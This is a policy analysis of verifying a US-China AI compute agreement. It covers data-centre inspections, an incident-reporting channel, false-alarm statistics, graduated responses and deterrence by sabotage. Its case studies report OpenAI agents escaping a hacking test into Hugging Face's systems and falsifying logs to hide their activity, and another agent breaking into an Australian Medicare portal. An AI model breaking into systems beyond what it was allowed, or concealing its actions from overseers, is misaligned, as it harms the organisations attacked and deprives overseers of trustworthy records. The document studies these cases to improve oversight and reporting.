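Wan and colleagues expect checks on frontier AI to stay light, relying on reporting duties and agreed triggers rather than deep access to models or data. That is a fair prediction for an agreement among many states, but their own results suggest that strict checks are more feasible between the United States and China, which are close in AI capability and each have much to gain from seeing the other's data centres. The two are less evenly matched in chips, where the United States has far more to declare.

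### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors see enough to judge compliance while the host covers sensitive items unrelated to the suspected breach. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the rules for this in a challenge inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that anything hidden is harmless, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look from the doorway. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team.

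No treaty applies these rules to data centres, but many would carry over. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors check the identifying numbers on chips against a declared inventory, read activity logs and attach numbered seals that show tampering. The next table shows how a visit to a declared site with 20,000 chips might work.

| Subject | What inspectors could do | What the host could refuse |
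|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count the servers and read identifying numbers on a random sample | Close-up photographs of boards the company designed itself |
| Power and cooling | Read meters and photograph transformers and cooling units | Engineering drawings of a new cooling system |
| Network | Follow every cable that leaves the building and check the seals on network taps | The content of the traffic |
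| Computing records | Choose records for the trusted cluster to test | Direct access to code, model weights and training data |
| Staff | Ask what each hall is for and who runs it | Questions about research methods |

Chemical weapons inspectors ask the host's staff to take photographs for them. The same practice would let an AI company check each picture before it left the building. Nuclear inspectors accept escorts, searches of their equipment and cameras that don't transmit live. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the officers who escort inspectors to protect a plant's confidential information.

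A few of the rules for inspecting chemical plants would work badly in a data centre. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect business secrets and still leave the chemicals for inspectors to examine, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. Restricting inspectors to a few rooms would also help a cheat who kept the forbidden work in one place. If that work were in one of ten similar halls and inspectors could enter three, they would have only a 30 per cent chance of choosing the hall that held it.

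The timetable is also too slow. The host may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors land, but it can then keep them out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours, giving it as much as five days in all. Inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

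The hardware would be much harder to remove, since twenty thousand H100s in standard eight-chip servers weigh more than 300 tonnes. Managed access is therefore strongest at undeclared sites, where the presence of the chips would itself be the breach and inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips had computed. At declared sites, inspectors would depend on evidence collected before the visit, such as the hashes from network taps.

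### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable measurement can reveal whether an AI system will cause harm, and that attempts to interpret a model's internal workings haven't yet produced evidence all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker one to a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure power.

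A more basic difference is that a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to protect secrets better than the IAEA does. The IAEA's record is encouraging, since an agency report that Baker cites found no substantiated case of anyone disclosing its confidential safeguards information. However, few of the agency's files could give a thief a finished product worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

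Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely use its procedures from 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. An AI agreement should therefore let technical experts update the inspection manual without asking each country to ratify the change.

Skilled staff would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. But governments can afford to pay 100 inspectors $500,000 each, which would total $50 million, less than a tenth of the price of 20,000 H100s. The greater danger is that inspectors will later take jobs with the companies they inspected or those companies' rivals.

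Baker nevertheless concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. Governments would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and to start with a limited inspection system that they can expand. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, which is reassuring, but they have not been tested hard because few states are known to have tried to cheat them.

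Some critics oppose AI arms control altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. Nuclear weapons had the same potential and rivals still limited them, although by then each side had enough to destroy the other.

### How long an inspectorate takes

| Regime | Negotiation | When checks began | Total time |
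|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreements | Agency founded in 1957 | Model text in the early 1970s | About 14 years |
| INF Treaty | 1981 to 1987 | 1988 | Almost 7 years |
| START | 1982 to 1991 | In force in 1994 | About 12 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | In force in 1997 | About 17 years |
| New START | 2009 to 2010 | 2011 | Less than 2 years |

New START was quick to negotiate because both governments already had trained inspectors and methods they had used for two decades. AI negotiators have neither. If they took six years, as the INF negotiators did, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers would need less than 1/700 of the original compute to reach the same capability. This is another reason to settle the level of a compute cap late in the talks.

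Signing a treaty doesn't guarantee that it will take effect. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and announced its withdrawal in 2019 (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Monitoring can sometimes go ahead anyway. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its organisation has built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

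### Which inspectorate to choose

To verify a first agreed limit, the United States and China should inspect each other rather than rely on an international agency. This would be faster, and each government would trust its own experts more than an international official. Washington has also already rejected anything resembling global control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would keep the number of visiting inspectors small.

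Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges are not enough and want a new international organisation. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They are right that an agreement with many members would need one. If India opened its data centres, for example, neither Chinese nor American inspectors alone would satisfy everyone. But waiting for such an organisation could delay the first visits by a decade.

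Chennery and colleagues propose that governments oversee their own laboratories first and build an international inspectorate later. Domestic oversight would give officials useful practice, but Beijing and Washington would have little reason to believe each other's reports on their own companies. The two governments should therefore also set up a small joint office early on, with some staff from countries both accept, to keep the chip register and look after seals and cameras. A larger organisation could later take over the office and its records.

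The United States and China could practise inspections before they agree on any limit. In the years before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished, several governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants to learn what inspectors needed to see. Each country could run a similar trial at one of its own data centres, then invite a few of the other's engineers to the next one.

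## Handling incidents and suspected breaches

A government could mistake an AI accident that affects it for an attack, or a faulty power meter for cheating. Rivals need a quick way to explain accidents and a more careful way to check whether a suspected breach is real. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 covers only incidents. The two governments have no procedure for breaches because they have not agreed on any limits.

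### The parts of an incident channel

A channel has to start with a duty on AI companies to report serious incidents at home. In October Lee and Hedlin wrote that neither American nor Chinese companies supply the information it would need. American bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, and the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between Trump and leading technology companies, does not require them to notify a regulator. But California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them about 72 hours to do so, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's records.

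The two governments must then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh would count only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

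*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets an even higher threshold, defining an AI catastrophe as one that could kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This matches the top tier of a Chinese disaster plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, so it would be a good trigger for alerting the two presidents at any hour, but it is much too high for routine warnings.

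The people at each end must understand what they are reading. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing each foreign ministry with a technical agency. The State Department would work with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Agencies may fight over this role, since Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no institution in either country is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models. Each side could still name a few duty officers now and settle that responsibility later.

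An agreed message format saves time and reduces mistranslation. *Incident reporting*, a short policy memo, proposes that a state send a summary within 48 hours, covering the model, the failure, its effects, whether it is contained and what will happen next. An early message should also state what the sender does not know.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Unreleased American research model running about 400 agents |
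| Event | Agents left a test environment and entered a Chinese hospital group's servers |
| Intent | No government body ordered it or knew of it |
| Containment | Developer stopped the agents at 11:30 UTC; other copies may be running |
| Unknown | Whether the agents changed any files |
| Request | Check the listed network addresses and keep all logs |
| Next update | Within six hours |

Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. Leaving out accusations makes sense, but a sender should say so if the agents came from its own country, because the recipient needs that fact most.

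Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A notice describing an unrepaired flaw would show the recipient's hackers where to look. Companies would also report less if their admissions led to foreign lawsuits or sanctions, so *Incident reporting* recommends a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system between the two states. The sender could withhold the technique until engineers had fixed the flaw. The recipient could promise not to use the message as evidence but keep the right to act on evidence it had gathered itself.

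### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that rang unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to receive and decode. It carried text instead of speech, so each side could write in its own language and think before replying. Operators tested it every hour. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a similar line to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, and a hotline would suit that case. For most AI incidents, direct contact between engineers would be more useful.

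The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better model for everyday work. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement gave captains a set of signals and banned simulated attacks on each other's ships. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them, including in most of the hostile years of the early 1980s. The agreement lasted partly because the officers who dealt with the problem ran it themselves.

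AI agents could have similar rules of conduct. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

Existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing have failed when they were needed. Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer American calls after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the military telephone link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. The link also requires 48 hours' notice of a call, which is too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack.

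Elmgren and Koh would house the AI channel in civilian agencies and keep it in regular use. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before anyone intervenes. The two governments may need both, but the civilian channel should not depend on the military one, since Beijing has left calls on military lines unanswered in protest.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries signed in 1998. China cancelled meetings under that agreement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so scheduling regular meetings does not guarantee that they will happen. A weekly test message that the other side must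 acknowledge would at least show, before a crisis, whether the channel still worked.

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found that the first recovered action took place on 9 July 2026. The agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By then they had taken 17,613 recorded actions. VOA reports that they had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which is a reason not to rely on a developer's records alone.

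OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the two companies finally made the connection:

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company about the attack without recognising its own part in it.
- On 19 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked a software store connected to their test environment, and began cancelling the credentials they had used.
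- On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

If the agents had entered a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen a large attack by American AI models starting on 11 July, and Washington could not have explained it before 20 July, however good the hotline was. The channel should therefore let the country under attack ask questions, as well as let the country where the attack originated disclose it. Beijing could send the attackers' network addresses and the credentials they had used, and Washington would have to ask its AI companies about them within a day. Comparing credentials solved the Hugging Face case, and a formal query might have prompted that comparison a week earlier.

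Outsiders also need to be able to examine how the developer responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. A foreign government should not accept an inquiry whose scope the company has chosen.

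### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent, working without the safeguards applied to public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

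| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first two stages make up the 84 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia. It emailed a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency that ran the portal had not noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

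An instant line between the two governments could have saved at most the last nine days. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved at least 26 more days, and finding the breach on the day it happened would have saved up to 55. How quickly one government can warn the other through any channel therefore depends on detection and reporting at home, so governments should put more effort into those than into the line.

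Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. A reporting deadline should therefore start when a company has good reason to suspect an incident, not when it has finished investigating. Because a company that never looks for incidents would never trigger the deadline, the law should also require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. Monitoring after the fact is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 GPUs to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

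The two cases also show how strongly the threshold affects which incidents lead to a notice. The next table lists whether each proposed trigger would have produced a notice if the victims had been Chinese.

| Proposed trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Doubtful | No |
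| Urgent, large-scale response needed (Elmgren and Koh) | Possibly | No |
| Dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage | No | No |

California's reporting law would probably have missed both cases too, because it generally counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Triolo's trigger is the best one for technical staff, because a government that finds foreign agents in its health system will want an explanation even if they did little harm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A small office could handle that number of notices if it passed only the most serious ones to ministers.

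### What an alarm proves

A suspected breach needs more caution, because most alarms will be false if most sites obey the rules. Suppose 1 site in 200 is in violation, and a check catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of honest sites. The probability that an alarm is right is:

(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.083

If ten of 2,000 sites were in violation and a check flagged nine of them along with about 100 compliant sites, only about 8 per cent of the flagged sites would be in violation. A clean result would be much more reliable, since only about one in 1,900 of the sites that passed would be in violation.

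A government can better tell real breaches from false alarms by retesting flagged sites with a different method. Reliability improves quickly with further checks if each is independent and equally accurate.

| Checks that a site has failed | Violators flagged, of 10 | Honest sites flagged, of 1,990 | Probability of a real breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 99.5 | 8% |
| Two | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.2 | 97% |

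Requiring three failed checks means missing about a quarter of violators. The checks must also be independent, because a second reading from a faulty meter doesn't confirm a breach.

At a declared data centre, the verifier can start with the least intrusive follow-up, asking for more of the records behind the stored hashes. It can then re-run the disputed work on the trusted cluster, and visit the site only if the discrepancy remains. At an undeclared building, it might compare power records with new satellite images before asking to go in. The host should have to preserve its logs from the moment it receives a query, or it could destroy evidence before the verifier follows up.

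### Who discusses the evidence

Rivals need a private place to compare evidence, because a government that has made a public accusation finds it hard to withdraw it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes over their first missile treaties. The commission privately resolved several ambiguous cases, but it could not settle the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American intelligence detected in 1983. The Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke one of the treaties.

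Six years would be far too long for AI, since a party that cheated might catch up with its rival within months. The parties should therefore set deadlines in advance, such as three days for an explanation, two weeks for re-running disputed work and a month for a visit. If the host missed a deadline, it would lose the benefit of the doubt, and the other side could move to the next step without its consent.

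### Choosing a response

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Let C be the cost of ignoring a real breach divided by the cost of acting against an innocent state. Acting is worthwhile once the probability of a breach, P, is high enough:

P > 1 / (1 + C)

Asking about a suspected breach that turns out not to have happened does very little harm, so C is large and weak evidence is enough to justify asking. But withdrawing over a mistaken suspicion could destroy a working agreement. The values of C below are illustrative.

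| Response | Effect on the suspected state | Main weakness | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Must explain the alarm and supply records | A cheat can stall | 50 | 2% |
| Challenge inspection | Must admit inspectors to a suspected site | The accuser may reveal its sources or find nothing | 10 | 9% |
| Suspension of benefits | Loses chip licences or other advantages for a time | Works only if the benefits are valuable | 1 | 50% |
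| Sanctions | Suffers wider trade or financial penalties | They hurt both economies and invite retaliation | 0.5 | 67% |
| Withdrawal | Loses the other side's restraint | It ends the limit as well as the breach | 0.1 | 91% |

On these figures, a single alarm justifies asking a question but not quite a challenge inspection. Two failed checks justify suspending benefits, and three justify any of the five responses. A government that feared a decisive AI breakthrough would see more harm in ignoring a breach and would act sooner. Challenge inspections also need to be easier to request than they are for chemical weapons, where no state has ever requested one.

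Suspending benefits is the most useful penalty because it is proportionate and easy to reverse. Washington could pause chip licences granted under the agreement and restore them after a satisfactory visit. The threat is weak if Washington withholds the same chips for other reasons, as it did days before the Shenzhen meeting. The agreement should therefore reserve some licences that can be suspended only for a breach. China would need something comparable to suspend, such as guaranteed exports of critical minerals. Neither side should suspend inspections as a penalty, because it would know less about the state it suspected.

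Sanctions would have to come from individual governments and their allies, because China and the United States can each veto penalties at the UN Security Council. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 avoided the veto through a "snapback" procedure, which let a single party restore UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its legality. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a similar procedure that could be used against it.

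When one state withdraws from an agreement, the other is protected only if it still has time to respond. A departing government should therefore have to give notice and admit inspectors throughout the notice period, so that its rival can see what it is preparing. These requirements would not stop a state that planned to cheat in secret. A very frightened government may also prefer to tolerate a cheat, as in Gan's model.

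### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under their proposal, states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence and, knowing this, no state would make one.

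Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival has good reason to act before the project is complete. If the project succeeds, its owner may gain overwhelming power, and if the owner loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. The rival could begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. They argue that large AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks, so the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy.

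They also suggest that governments could make it more stable by making clear in advance how they might escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing enough transparency to show which projects are harmless. The proposal is attractive to anyone enforcing a limit because it offers a frightened government an alternative to tolerating a cheat or joining a race.

It also needs better evidence than governments are likely to have. On the figures above, a state that attacked after a single alarm would hit an innocent site about 11 times out of 12. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake, whereas a bid for superintelligence might look like any other large training run until late in the process. An important advance in algorithms might leave no outward sign. A government could easily strike too early or wait too long.

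Sabotage may not achieve much either. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and a well-funded state could resume work at another site. The threat of sabotage would also make ordinary verification harder, because it encourages states to bury, scatter and hide their data centres, and because reporting a site to a rival would tell it where to strike.

Escalation is the most serious danger. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so the target might not believe the threat. If the target did not back down, the state that made the threat would have to choose between losing credibility and risking a nuclear war. Supporters of such threats can reply that deterrence needs only a believable risk, and that a covert cyberattack would be less provocative than a missile. But a cyberattack is also a weaker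 deterrent if the victim can repair the damage in a few weeks.

Threats of sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. If Beijing expected Washington to attack its AI projects, an incident like the one at Hugging Face would look like the start of an attack. A government that relied on threats of sabotage for deterrence would therefore have a greater need for a working incident channel. The two countries should not authorise sabotage as a penalty in any agreement, because each would then have a legal excuse to attack on disputed evidence. They could still ban all cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, which would go further than Sisson's rule and leave less room for a fatal misunderstanding.
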